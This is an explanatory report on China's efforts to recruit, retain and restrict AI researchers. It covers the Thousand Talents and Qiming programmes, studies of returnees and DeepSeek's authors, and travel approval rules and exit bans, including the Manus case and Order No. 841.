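# China's policy on AI talent: recruitment, returnees, travel curbs and responses to US visa restrictions

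## How does Beijing recruit researchers from abroad?

China's central authorities, the Communist Party and the state (together called "Beijing" here), try to attract, train and keep the scientists and engineers who develop artificial intelligence. Beijing recruits researchers from abroad, but relies increasingly on home-trained researchers, whose whole recorded education and career has been at institutions in China. It also restricts foreign travel by leading AI staff, who reportedly need official permission before any trip abroad under a rule whose text Beijing has not published. Some people are also subject to exit bans, which are formal decisions that a named person may not leave China. Order No. 841, a regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet, has allowed these bans in some technology cases since 15 September 2026. Beijing also protests when the United States restricts Chinese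 students and researchers.

China recruits abroad because demand for people who can build AI systems has grown faster than universities can train them, and employers are bidding for the few who have experience. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had offered AI specialists pay rises of up to 150%, and that Chinese firms were poaching from one another. Strider's *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, a blog post by a company that sells security intelligence, puts China's need for skilled AI workers at nearly six million by 2030. That figure must include many ordinary engineers, while the recruitment programmes target a far smaller group of researchers with doctorates and a record at leading foreign institutions.

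Several bodies carry out Beijing's policy. The Party's Central Organization Department, which controls senior appointments, led the best-known recruitment plan, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reportedly oversees its main successor. The Ministry of Commerce controls technology exports, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs responds to the US government on visas.

### The Thousand Talents Plan

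China's talent programmes, state schemes that offer selected researchers money, posts or status, long predate the competition over AI. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024), a study by the leading US scientific advisory body, traces them to 1987, when Chinese ministries began paying academics to return. The sums were modest, and few senior academics came back full-time. By the end of 2003, one education ministry scheme had given 2,218 returning professors an average of about 65,000 yuan each.

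Li Yuanchao, who took over the Organization Department after the Party congress of 2007, thought a Party campaign could change this. The Thousand Talents Plan followed in 2008 and aimed to bring 1,000 leading academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55 from overseas. City Party committees listed the skills they lacked and announced recruitment targets. The Beijing municipal government promised 500 recruits in five years and Guangzhou 300. The inland city of Jinan promised 150, which the National Academies consider beyond its capacity. Missing a target apparently did not harm officials' careers.

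The plan grew into several tracks, including one for entrepreneurs. The table shows the four that mattered for researchers. The terms of the full-time and part-time tracks come from the National Academies. *Bootstrapping Science*, an economic evaluation by Ash, Cai and colleagues (2024), gives the terms of the youth track, known as Young Thousand Talents. The terms for foreign experts come from the Communist Party of China Central Organization Department's *Detailed Rules for the “Thousand Talents Program” High-Level Foreign Expert Project* (2011). A US dollar was worth roughly seven yuan.

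| Track | Eligible | Time in China | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | Under 55, working overseas | Permanent move | 3.5 million yuan for research, 1 to 1.5 million to settle, 400,000 a year in extra salary |
| Part-time | As above | Two to three months a year | 500,000 yuan for research, 30,000 for each month in China, use of an apartment |
| Youth | Under 40, in science or engineering, with a degree or three years' research at a top foreign university | Permanent move | Bonus of about $75,000, research funds of $154,000 to $460,000 |
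| Foreign expert | Up to 65, not of Chinese descent | At least three years, nine months in each | 1 million yuan from the state, 3 to 5 million for research from the employer |

In the foreign-expert track, a university or company found a candidate, reached a preliminary understanding with them and filed a report with the provincial or ministerial office for foreign experts to apply. The State Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs had specialists assess the candidate. A special projects office then convened a second panel, and a central working group gave the final approval. The employer signed a contract only after that approval. If the recruit broke the contract, the state could stop its support and recover part of the subsidy.

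By 2018 the plan had taken in between 7,000 and 8,000 people, but many had not moved to China. In a sample of 501 of the first 1,500 participants, which the National Academies cite, 73.5% held part-time places. The youth track required recruits to move. Ash and colleagues count 3,589 youth awards in all, with the annual number rising from 152 in 2011 to 1,228 in 2017. The average youth recruit was just under 35. About 60% of the group's postdoctoral posts had been in the United States, but 39% of their doctorates came from Chinese universities, so many had spent a few years abroad after a Chinese education. Nearly all were returnees, a term for Chinese researchers who studied or worked abroad and now work in China, whether or not a state programme recruited them. AI was never the plan's main focus, and computer science accounted for under 5% of the youth recruits' publications.

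### US investigations and the end of publicity

The part-time track caused the friction with Washington. A scientist who keeps a US post and spends every summer in a Chinese laboratory can pass on results year after year, while one who trains in the United States and then goes home takes knowledge along only once. The National Academies note that some participants may have set up laboratories in China that mirrored their American ones. US funding agencies expect grant holders to declare part-time posts in China, and many of the cases that followed depended on whether they had done so.

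The Federal Bureau of Investigation circulated a note on Chinese talent programmes in 2015. A year later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US biomedical research, became aware of foreign interference in work it paid for. In June 2019 the Department of Energy barred its employees and contractors from certain foreign programmes, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 extended a ban on Chinese and Russian programmes to federally funded researchers. A court found the most prominent defendant, Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, guilty of concealing his Thousand Talents affiliation. The campaign also hurt people who never went to court. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) cites a 2023 *Science* article by Jeffrey Mervis, which reported that the NIH inquiries upended hundreds of lives and destroyed scores of academic careers.

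Beijing stopped promoting the plan around 2018. In 2019 it folded the tracks into a High-End Foreign Expert Recruitment Program, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, now lists the old tracks as "absorbed" in its programme tracker. The new programme gives priority to fields in which China depends on foreign technology. Under the 2019 notice, which CSET has translated, foreigners cannot apply themselves; a Chinese company, university or institute must apply on their behalf. Programme names have since changed so often that the US Department of Defense stopped updating its list of Chinese programmes.

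### Qiming

In August 2023, Reuters reported on a second successor to the Thousand Talents Plan, in an investigation that the South China Morning Post published as *Tech war*. Reuters relied on three anonymous people with knowledge of the matter and on more than 500 government documents from 2019 to 2023. It found that Beijing had revived the plan about two years after it stopped promoting it. The main replacement was Qiming ("Enlightenment"), under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The three people said signing bonuses were typically 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and that recruits also received subsidies to buy a home. The ministry did not answer Reuters' questions.

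Evidence beyond the anonymous sources supports Qiming's existence. Local policy documents mention it, one Beijing university named a staff member as a 2021 recipient, and Japan's science agency, JST, lists an "Enlightenment Plan" among China's schemes for attracting people from overseas. Central government websites omit the programme and Beijing does not publicise its awardees, which Reuters' anonymous sources attribute to Qiming's sensitivity. The reported size of the bonuses also comes from those sources. A headhunter's advertisement offered more, up to 15 million yuan per researcher, and promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate.

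Thousands applied, but Reuters could not establish how many came. Figures from Zhuji, a small city in Zhejiang province, suggest that far fewer came than applied. The city reported more than 200 applicants to talent programmes in October 2022, mainly to Qiming, while only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had returned to China. Two of Reuters' sources said that Chinese chip specialists abroad distrusted the political climate at home and doubted that the programmes would last. Others feared an American investigation, and Chinese companies sometimes responded by offering them jobs at foreign subsidiaries.

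Almost all the specific evidence here concerns semiconductors. Reuters' sources named chips as an example of Qiming's "sensitive" or "classified" fields, and the recipient Reuters identified works on integrated circuits. Reuters documented no AI recruits, though the programme may well cover AI. CSET's tracker lists two national AI schemes, both from 2018, but both train people at Chinese universities. The clearest documents on AI recruitment come from local government.

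### Local schemes, the K visa and the 15th Five-Year Plan

By 2019 local governments had started at least 183 programmes of their own, according to the National Academies. In measures published by China Daily, the Beijing municipal government promises returnees more funding for their start-ups and lists AI as a priority, along with healthcare and integrated circuits. It also favours returnees for residency permits, which the city rations. Applicants need at least a master's degree in science, engineering or medicine from a highly ranked foreign university. They must also have studied abroad for at least a year and returned within the past three years. The city may relax the ranking requirement for key industries. Shenzhen offers qualified returnees subsidies worth more than $700,000, according to Strider.

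Recruits may receive much less than the advertised sums. Zhejiang's Kunpeng Plan set out to attract 200 technology experts in five years and had 48 by June 2022. Wenzhou, a city in the province, advertised support of up to 200 million yuan for each expert. In 2022 the city's Party personnel office assigned 85 million yuan to Kunpeng and similar programmes, less than half the advertised maximum for one person. Other departments may have added money, but few recruits can have received anything near the maximum. Huzhou, also in Zhejiang, also pays employers up to 1.5 million yuan when a candidate they recommend wins a place in the Qiming programme.

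The national government has also added funding and a new visa. In July 2025, while the Trump administration was cutting American research budgets, the National Natural Science Foundation, the state's main funder of basic research, opened an extra round of its overseas fund for scientists under 40, according to The East is Read's *China adds science funding for young global talents* (2025). In August Premier Li Qiang signed a decree creating the K visa for young foreigners in science and technology, effective 1 October, according to China Daily's *China rolls out new visa type for young science talent* (2025). The main change is that applicants need no invitation from a Chinese employer. Holders may take part in scientific, educational and cultural exchanges and start or conduct a business, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science,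 Technology Professionals*. State television said that graduates and staff of "renowned" universities and research institutes would qualify, though the South China Morning Post pointed out that nobody had defined "young".

Hope (2025) found in *Talent Policies Drive Tech Race While Party Courts Sinologists* that Chinese embassy websites still did not mention the visa in mid-November, six weeks after it was due to start. Officials gave no reason, but Hope suggests that an online backlash contributed, since many young Chinese could not find work and resented the prospect of foreign competition. The visa would do nothing for the talent programmes' main recruits, Chinese citizens abroad, who do not need one.

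The 15th Five-Year Plan sets the framework for 2026 to 2030. Strider reports that the national plan proposes a "world-class talent engine", with research autonomy and internationally competitive pay for leading experts, and an immigration system for high-technology talent. The capital has its own version, the Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), which the municipal people's congress approved on 29 January. In it, the city promises to recruit top people worldwide in key fields, write separate support policies for each priority industry and accept more international postdoctoral researchers. The talent section of the city's plan sets no headcount or budget.

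### Do the programmes work?

Researchers have studied the youth track most closely, because Beijing once published the names of its recruits. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang examined the first four cohorts in *Science* in 2023. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, they first compared 399 researchers who accepted the award with 73 who turned it down. By number of publications, those who accepted were in the top 15% of early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames, while those who declined were in the top 10%. The offer appealed most to people who did not yet have a laboratory of their own. Of those who accepted, 14% already held a faculty post abroad, compared with 89% of those who declined.

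The team then matched the returnees with similar scientists who had stayed in academia abroad. After returning, the recruits published 27% more papers than these peers, and 2.4 times as many papers as last author, the position that usually marks the head of the laboratory. The last-author figure fell to 1.4 times after adjustment for funding and team size. Much of this gain therefore came from money and students, which the programme was designed to supply. The programme cost less than 0.5% of China's academic research budget, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*.

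Comparing award holders with scientists who stayed abroad cannot separate the effect of the award from the effect of moving to China. *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) comes closer by comparing them with scientists who moved to China without the award. It traced 1,563 recruits and matched as many as possible with such scientists whose yearly publications and citations had followed the same trend beforehand. The award holders then published about 0.9 more papers a year and received 18% more citations than their matches. The advantage was smaller for later cohorts, perhaps because universities had begun to offer similar packages to everyone or because the data ended too soon after their move. Selection committees may also have seen promise that a publication record does not show, in which case the award explains less of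 the advantage.

Ash and colleagues are less positive. They find that recruits published less for about three years after the move and more afterwards, leaving output roughly flat over six years. Colleagues in the receiving departments published about 2% more each year, but their citation-weighted output did not rise. There was no effect when the recruit had a Chinese doctorate. They conclude that the track made good departments bigger without changing the trend of Chinese science.

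A 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang and colleagues finds larger benefits, but it covers all returnees, with or without an award. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that the number of scientists returning each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, in a sample drawn from elite journals. The quality of local scientists' work, as measured by citations, rose by 8% in the year they first wrote a paper with a returnee and by about 15% three years on. Stronger scientists also became more likely to return, though almost entirely in chemistry. Returning life scientists fell behind their peers in the United States.

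These studies do not settle the question for AI. The working paper covers chemistry, physics, the life sciences and a few general journals. Huang and colleagues list computer science among the fields where the award helped more, but they do not separate out AI. Recent departures from the United States are suggestive at most. A CNN tally carried by KEYT in 2025 counted at least 85 scientists who had left US posts for full-time jobs in China since the start of 2024, including more than half a dozen AI experts. It does not show how many came through a recruitment programme and how many left because of US budget cuts and scrutiny.

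### The charge of technology theft

American officials believe China uses the programmes to obtain technology it could not buy. A spokesman for the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center told Reuters that hiring the right person is often as good as acquiring the technology, and that recruitment that creates conflicts of interest puts national and economic security at risk. Beijing calls US accusations of theft politically motivated. It has described the Thousand Talents Plan as a way to build an innovative economy while respecting intellectual property.

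US officials acknowledge that poaching talent is not illegal. Researchers break the law if they hide a Chinese affiliation while taking federal money, hand over proprietary information or violate export controls. Since October 2022, those controls have also restricted US citizens and permanent residents from helping to develop advanced chips in China. Other countries recruit researchers from abroad too. Ash and colleagues list comparable schemes in India, Brazil and Australia, and Huang and colleagues point to the special visas that the United States and Germany use to attract foreign researchers.

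The Thousand Talents Plan stood out for the scale of its part-time track, which paid people to serve two employers, one of them often funded by the US government. The American complaint is strong against that arrangement, but much weaker against someone who resigns, moves to China and works there openly, as the youth track required. Lieber's offence, too, was concealment, not theft. Qiming makes concealment harder to detect. The Thousand Talents website once named its awardees, so a US university could look up its own staff. American scrutiny has since helped to push the programmes into secrecy, and universities can no longer make that check.

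## Does Chinese AI depend on returnees?

Researchers who evaluated the talent programmes did not separate out AI, so the names on companies' research papers are better evidence of who builds Chinese AI systems. Outsiders have looked most closely at DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started in 2023. Its R1 model of January 2025 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as o1, a leading OpenAI model of the time, and many press reports credited a young team educated in China. The reports seem to have been broadly right about where the team was educated. But DeepSeek is unusual among Chinese AI companies, and a returnee founded one of its main rivals.

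### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers?

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of everyone credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. The researchers, from the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, looked up each name in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, and collected institutional affiliations as far back as 1989. They counted authors with only Chinese affiliations as home-trained. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published their update, which added two more DeepSeek papers. The percentages in the table are shares of the authors with known affiliations.

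| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Home-trained | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation, past or present | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five years or more in the United States | 9 | 13 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Average citations, authors with a US affiliation | about 2,200 | 4,108 |

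The 2026 figures exclude 85 of the 356 authors, whose affiliations are unknown. The home-trained share of all authors would be 41% (145 of 356) if none of the 85 was home-trained and 65% (230 of 356) if all of them were. The true share is probably in the upper part of that range. In 2025, the ten authors with OpenAlex profiles but no listed institution averaged only 4.4 publications, and Zegart and Johnston inferred that they were junior staff, who have had less time to go abroad.

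DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 people, but only 148 of them worked in research and engineering. Another 30 labelled data, 17 worked in business and compliance, and two had mixed roles. Support staff may be less likely to have foreign research careers, so the headline share may overstate how many of the researchers are home-trained. Zegart and Johnston also identified a "Key Team" of 31 people who appear on every paper, nearly all of them in research and engineering. In the 2026 update, only ten of the 31 were home-trained, a much lower share than among all the authors.

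The 80 authors with US ties seem to matter out of proportion to their number. They averaged 4,108 citations, the most of any group in the update. In 2025 the 49 authors with US ties made up less than a quarter of those with citation data but had almost half of the citations. A few famous people raise such averages. The median for the 49 was only 565, though that was still more than double the median for all authors. Returnees may also improve their local colleagues' work, as Ru, Tang and colleagues found in other sciences.

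In 2025, 31 of the 49 authors with US ties had a US affiliation for just one year. In the 2026 update, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to remain there, but only 13 had spent five years or more in the country, so this comparison rests on a small sample.

### Are the career records right?

OpenAlex uses an algorithm to decide which papers belong to the same person. This is difficult with Chinese names because names that differ in Chinese characters often look identical in the Latin alphabet. The algorithm may merge several people into one profile, which gives an author somebody else's employers and citations. It may also split one person's work across several profiles and so hide a period abroad.

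Zegart and Johnston name Liang as an example of a researcher who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but their record of him appears to merge more than one person's profile. He took his bachelor's and master's degrees at Zhejiang University and then built a hedge fund in China. In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with Liang, the interviewer remarks that he "has always maintained a local background". 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) describes his fund as the only leading Chinese quantitative fund that started with a local team.

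Other records look doubtful. The 65 US institutions that Zegart and Johnston list for the 49 authors include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Houston, the drug companies Pfizer, Amgen and Otsuka, and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. Among the Key Team, Jiashi Li has a past affiliation with Hoshi University, a Japanese pharmacy school, and Dejian Yang has one with Pharmaron, which does contract research for drug companies. Zhenda Xie's record shows eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an affiliation with Optica, an optics research society, which would suit a physicist better than a language-model engineer.

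Zegart accepted the medical affiliations as real, saying in a July 2025 podcast from the Hoover Institution (2025) that some of the authors had been in medical and bioengineering programmes. Her host, Elizabeth Economy, thought this fitted Liang's practice of hiring from different fields. Some of these affiliations may be genuine, since a company that labels data might want people with medical training. But Zegart also said she had expected the authors to cluster in the computer science departments of Stanford, Berkeley and MIT. Instead they were scattered across 26 states, with no more than three at any institution. Random mismatches would produce such a scatter, and a single misattributed paper could look like a one-year stay.

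Zegart and Johnston's count of Key Team members who had never worked or studied outside China also fell, from 14 in 2025 to ten a year later. The 2025 count covered the 28 of 31 members for whom they had affiliations. The team should be the same 31 people in both years, because anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. At least four of them may have acquired a foreign affiliation within about a year, but more probably their OpenAlex profiles changed.

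Nobody appears to have published a critique of the matching in the DeepSeek study, but several researchers have tested or criticised OpenAlex itself. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, compared its profiles with publication lists for 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They judged its precision, the share of papers in a profile that belong to that person, to be "not high" in any of the three regions. They found three unrelated sets of institutions under the name Zhiguo Zhang, probably belonging to three different people. OpenAlex had also split the work of 87 of the Chinese scholars across several profiles, compared with 54 of the Americans. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports an extreme case, a profile for one Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications.

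*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports a more favourable result. A manual check of 100 OpenAlex profiles of AI scientists found that 96% contained the right papers. But the study had also used email addresses and Google Scholar to match people, and its scientists had published at major conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer Chinese researchers took part.

Merged profiles make the home-trained share look too low because they add foreign affiliations. Split profiles, and foreign degrees that led to no publications, make it look too high. *The many faces of mobility* (2018) warned about split profiles for East Asian names in another database. The finding that a large part of DeepSeek's staff is home-trained would hold despite considerable error in both directions, though the exact share might not. The finding that US-linked authors are the most cited is much less secure,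 because a merged profile gains both foreign affiliations and other people's citations. The one-year stays and the wide spread of American institutions need checking against CVs before anyone relies on them.

### What Liang says about hiring

Liang went further than Zegart and Johnston, saying in the 2024 interview that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from overseas and that "they are all local". He described his staff as mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year and people who had graduated a few years earlier. He said that the world's top 50 experts might not be in China, but that perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself.

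Liang's claim is hard to reconcile with the OpenAlex records. The whole Key Team worked on the V2 paper, and half of the 28 members with known affiliations in 2025 are recorded as having spent time abroad. Matching errors may explain much of the gap. Liang may also have meant only that he had hired nobody directly from a foreign job, which would not rule out people who had studied or visited abroad. He also had an interest in making the claim, since it helps DeepSeek appeal to students at Chinese universities, where it has built recruiting links, according to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*.

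DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's reasons for hiring locally are consistent across interviews. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster, quotes him as saying that experienced people suit short-term goals, but that basic ability, creativity and passion matter more in the long run, and that China has plenty of candidates with those qualities. In a purported transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, he predicts that the shortage of AI talent will pass because people can be trained quickly. He compares it to earlier shortages of web developers, which he says ended within two or three years. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* translates the remarks but warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) also describes the viral remarks only as "widely attributed"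 to him.

DeepSeek's approach does not represent the whole industry. The 2024 interviewer told Liang that many Chinese AI companies were obsessed with recruiting from overseas, and ChinaTalk's introduction contrasts DeepSeek with labs that "have splurged on returnees".

### Most Chinese researchers in the United States have stayed

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) avoided much of the name problem by looking up each person on LinkedIn and on personal or university websites. Their study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, started from a random sample of 175 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, one of the most selective AI conferences. The papers had 675 authors, exactly 100 of whom had earned their first degree in China and were studying or working at US institutions in 2019.

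By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Few left despite the visa delays, the pandemic and the criminal cases against Chinese scientists, which often collapsed, in those years. The share who stayed is close to the historical rate. Nine in ten Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years, according to a CSET study cited in The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*

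The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) cites the Carnegie research and a study by another organisation as evidence that American technology companies still rely on engineers from China. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, another US think tank, calls this a "capture effect" and argues that Washington worries too much about having trained China's talent and too little about what it would lose by turning people away.

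### Is there a "reverse brain drain"?

Zegart and Johnston are more pessimistic about America's position. In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief based on their paper, they conclude that America's talent advantage is shrinking. They describe "reverse brain drain", the return of US-trained researchers to China, as a key way knowledge passes between the countries.

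The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang began with Chinese researchers in the United States and counted how many left. Zegart and Johnston began with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers and checked who had spent time abroad. If 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States and 100 go home to join 2,000 who never left, the United States keeps 90% of its Chinese researchers, and returnees make up less than 5% of those in China.

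The 70.3% figure cannot show how well the United States retains Chinese researchers, because the sample leaves out most of those who stayed. Someone who finished a doctorate in California and joined Google would almost never appear on a DeepSeek paper. The Carnegie figure of 87% is the better guide to retention, although it covers people already established by 2019 and may not hold for students who arrived later.

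A small number of departures can still matter. Of the ten researchers in the Carnegie sample who went to China, two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

### How individual researchers came back

Yang Zhilin is the best known of the ten. He graduated from Tsinghua University in 2015 and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author on widely cited papers. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, he returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and has raised more than a billion dollars. They mention no state programme in their account of his return.

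Bowen Zhou earned his doctorate at the University of Colorado Boulder and became chief scientist of IBM Watson. He returned to China for a senior post at JD.com, an online retailer, and later became director of the state-supported Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

Chunyuan Liao belongs to the Thousand Talents Plan, a state programme. After earning a doctorate at the University of Maryland, he worked at Fuji Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, and in 2012 he started HiScene, a Chinese company that makes image-recognition and augmented-reality technology. It is unclear whether the Thousand Talents award drew him back to China or came after he had returned.

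### More researchers are staying in China

Returnees may matter less over time, because more leading researchers seem never to leave China. Among NeurIPS 2019 authors with a first degree from China, 56% were studying or working at US institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of all sampled authors with a first degree from China rose from 29% to nearly half. The share of all sampled authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at US institutions fell from 59% to 42%. The 2022 study did not publish the proportion of Chinese graduates who stayed in China, but it noted that more were doing so.

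Sheehan and Zhuang attribute part of the change to better opportunities at home. Five or ten years earlier, Chinese researchers had few places in China to work at the forefront of AI, but several companies and universities there now train leading models. Programmes that pay people to come back don't benefit researchers who never left. Beijing has reportedly begun to limit some of these researchers' foreign travel, including that of staff at DeepSeek.

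## Which AI researchers need permission to leave China?

Beijing has not published a list of the AI researchers who need permission to travel abroad, or criteria for identifying them. News reports suggest that officials tell people individually. Those affected include founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and some of their spouses and children also need approval. Almost everything outsiders know about this requirement comes from anonymous sources. Order No. 841, by contrast, is a published regulation. It applies to people at any level who have broken rules such as those on exporting technology, and does not cover people solely because they are important.

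### From advice to approval

For years, China's state-owned companies have kept the passports of their senior executives, and Beijing has restricted travel by nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers. These controls largely did not cover private companies.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February 2025 that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), a Reuters summary of the Journal's report, says officials also discouraged executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries from visiting US allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and, when they returned, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. This was advice rather than an official ban (Nover,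 2025). It came from officials in the cities of Beijing and Shanghai and in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company is based.

Officials reportedly feared that travellers might give away confidential information about China's progress, or that a foreign government might detain them and use them as a bargaining chip. The Journal compared such a detention to the case of Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei executive whom Canada detained at Washington's request during the first Trump administration. One founder of a major AI start-up cancelled a US trip in 2024 on Beijing's instructions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but Timsina does not give his reason.

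In March 2025 The Information, a US technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that these employees could not leave the country without approval. The Decoder cautions in *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* that the order may have come from the company, not the state. A company worried about rivals hiring its engineers would have its own reason to hold their passports. It is also unclear how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees at the time had to hand over their passports.

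### The Manus exit bans

In March 2026, China barred two founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion and that Manus would close its Chinese operations. Chinese authorities quickly said they would review the deal, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026).

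The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, then summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition* notes that the newspaper had three sources for the meeting but two for the travel bans. The two men could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal*.

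The authorities ordered Meta to undo the purchase in April. In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the bans and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore, according to *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報. Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back for $2 billion. On 1 September it became independent again with its founders in charge, according to *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin (财新网). The plan to lift the bans came just as Meta and Manus were separating, which suggests that officials had used the bans to help undo the deal.

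Fortune notes that Beijing routinely imposes exit bans on people who may face investigation. The Manus case was unusual mainly because the two men lived abroad and the dispute concerned a foreign company's purchase of an AI team.

### The travel approval requirement

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some AI staff at private firms to get approval before travelling abroad (full text in ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba*, 2026). Some private-sector engineers previously had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission. Officials were now selecting people by their perceived importance to the country as well as by seniority or employer. Bloomberg could not establish how many people this covered, how senior they were or which jobs officials might add. The Ministry of Industry and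 Information Technology, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

In a second report, on 28 September, Bloomberg said officials had recently told well-known founders and the heads of strategically important companies about wider restrictions. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips, according to Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site. It is unclear whether this applies to the families of everyone under the travel approval requirement, and the rule does not stop all of them from travelling. Two of Bloomberg's sources knew of several specialists whom officials had told about the family rule, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site. Beijing reportedly plans to add more people over time.

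Many outlets have repeated these two reports, but their coverage relies on Bloomberg's anonymous sources and does not independently confirm the requirement. The requirement is still plausible, because three other news organisations, each with its own sources, had already reported official advice against travel, confiscated passports and exit bans. The evidence is weakest on how many people need approval and how often officials refuse it.

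### What Order No. 841 allows

Premier Li Qiang signed Order No. 841, a regulation of 19 articles, and the state news agency, Xinhua, announced it on 31 July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) describes safety warnings for travellers and rules for visa agents, but does not mention technology. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that officials at a press briefing also presented the order mainly as a way to protect Chinese citizens abroad, manage the entry of foreigners and regulate agents.

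The technology clause is in Article 4, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives in Chinese and English. The article creates three kinds of exit ban. Immigration authorities may bar people who have served administrative detention for travel-document fraud or illegal border crossing. State Council departments or provincial governments may bar people whose unlawful acts abroad endangered national security and interests. These two bans last six months to three years.

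The third ban applies to citizens who violate "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in ways that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The Ministry of Commerce and other State Council departments can impose it, and the article sets no minimum or maximum length. The departments must find a violation, but they need not show that it did any harm. The article also doesn't specify which "other regulations" count. Song and Guan expect the order to operate alongside data-security rules and export controls.

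Under Article 6, the department that imposes a ban must give the person a written statement of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it. But it need not tell the person anything if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Song and Guan mention only the first two exceptions, but the list in the Chinese text is open-ended. Technology cases could often qualify, because the ban exists to protect a form of national security. Someone under a secret ban might first learn of it from a border officer, who can tell them only what the department that imposed it has authorised.

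### How much did the order add?

The order names technology violations for the first time, but the government already had a very broad power to stop people leaving. Lawyers nonetheless describe the order as an expansion. Chen, Duan and Xie (2026), also of Han Kun, write that it adds new grounds to those in the existing law. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a briefing from the law firm DLA Piper, tells multinational companies that China can now bar its citizens from leaving in more circumstances.

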